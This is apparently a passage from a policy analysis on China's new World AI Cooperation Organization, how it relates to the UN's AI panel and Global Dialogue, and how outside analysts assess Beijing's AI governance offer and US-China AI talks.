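The UN already had two new bodies for AI. *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制* (潘, 2025) reported that the General Assembly voted on 26 August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses the risks, opportunities and effects of AI and presents an annual report to the Dialogue, where governments discuss policy. The Dialogue's meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Iraq, speaking for a bloc of developing countries and China, asked for sovereignty, fairness and transparency in AI governance. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the new bodies as a way to share knowledge, especially with developing countries.

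China answers that WAICO supports this work. The treaty invokes the UN Charter, and the foreign ministry said in November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), but he did not say that WAICO would answer to the UN. He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not be left to govern AI, a principle that applies equally to organisations led by China or the United States.

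Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) notes that WAICO operates outside the UN system. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that Beijing designed it as a counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI. She also sees it as a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI products. WAICO could compete with American and European institutions while cooperating with the UN, which is not Western-led in this sense.

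The two could divide the work fairly easily. The UN's panel studies AI and its Dialogue discusses it, but neither is meant to train officials or install weather-warning systems, which WAICO could do. The UN and WAICO could conflict over rules and standards, however. The treaty gives WAICO a role in "global governance", and Xi had said in November 2025 that it could help set governance rules. If it does, its members will have to reconcile those rules with whatever the UN produces, and WAICO will add to the "maze of rules" that Xue complained about.

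Official wording also changed slightly. In July 2025 the Chinese government's Action Plan called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, and Xue repeated the phrase in the interview. A year later, according to the ministry's English summary, Xi asked countries to recognise the UN's "important role". But one official summary is weak evidence of a change in policy. The evidence favours China's account of WAICO as a supplement to the UN, mainly because WAICO has not yet done anything that competes with the UN.

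### Outside assessments of the offer

Other analysts doubt how far Beijing's proposals will spread. Schaefer thinks WAICO may appeal to countries that cannot afford the best American models and resent following rules they did not write. But she notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations had little success, and she wants to see a broader range of members before concluding that this one is working. The five countries that signed on 31 July did not add much range, since they were similar to the original members.

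Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, is somewhat more impressed. She argues that the conference has grown from a showcase for domestic policy into a platform for China's global ambitions, and that its pitch seems to be working. Her evidence is the online audience, which rose from 253 million viewers in 2020 to over 2 billion in 2024. Those figures come from the organisers and end before Li Qiang proposed WAICO. They may reflect interest in Chinese technology more than agreement with Chinese diplomacy. Thome also notes that the prominent Western technologists and former officials who attended in earlier years were absent in 2026, and that little is known about how WAICO will work.

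Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, raises a different objection to the promise of equality. In his speech Xi said that AI should not erode the cultural uniqueness of other nations, a principle close to Tang's warning. Costigan tests this principle against Taiwan, which is developing a language model from its own government data and minority languages to depend less on Chinese models. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that. Taiwan is a hard test case because Beijing regards it as part of China and would not accept that the principle applies. But Costigan also accepts that China's offer matters to countries without leading AI companies, which is most of the world.

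Private companies complicate Beijing's plans, much as Song had feared. Xi promised continued openness, and on the eve of the conference the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a powerful model, Kimi K3. Schaefer thinks free Chinese models give Beijing a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. But she adds that advanced models are expensive to train, so companies have a growing incentive to charge for them, and that openly released models become riskier as they improve. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies cites media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some Chinese open-source models. Doing so would withhold something China's leaders have called an international public good.

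Arcesati also noted that the speech contained Xi's first known reference to the risk of losing control of AI specifically, although she doubts that Chinese leaders mean quite what Western safety researchers mean by it. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, suggests that Beijing takes safety more seriously now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, because a country that wants to lead has to engage with concerns that others share. She thinks safety may be one of the few subjects on which Chinese and American interests overlap.

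Xi and President Donald Trump had already decided at their May 2026 meeting in Beijing to launch an official dialogue on AI, according to CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. Tian's *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* reports that the People's Daily then called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation between China and the United States. But by 25 June, People's Daily Online's *AI for Good* (2026) was accusing American companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and putting up barriers to cooperation.

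An agreement to hold talks is much less than a grand bargain, so the dialogue does not contradict the pessimism that Kewalramani reported, but it does show that rivalry had not prevented direct contact. In November the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and issued a wide-ranging declaration on global governance. A reporter asked whether regular meetings of the three might weaken existing institutions, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026* (2026). Guo replied that China treats all countries as equals and would continue to practise "true multilateralism", but he did not say how the three-way meetings would fit with the UN.
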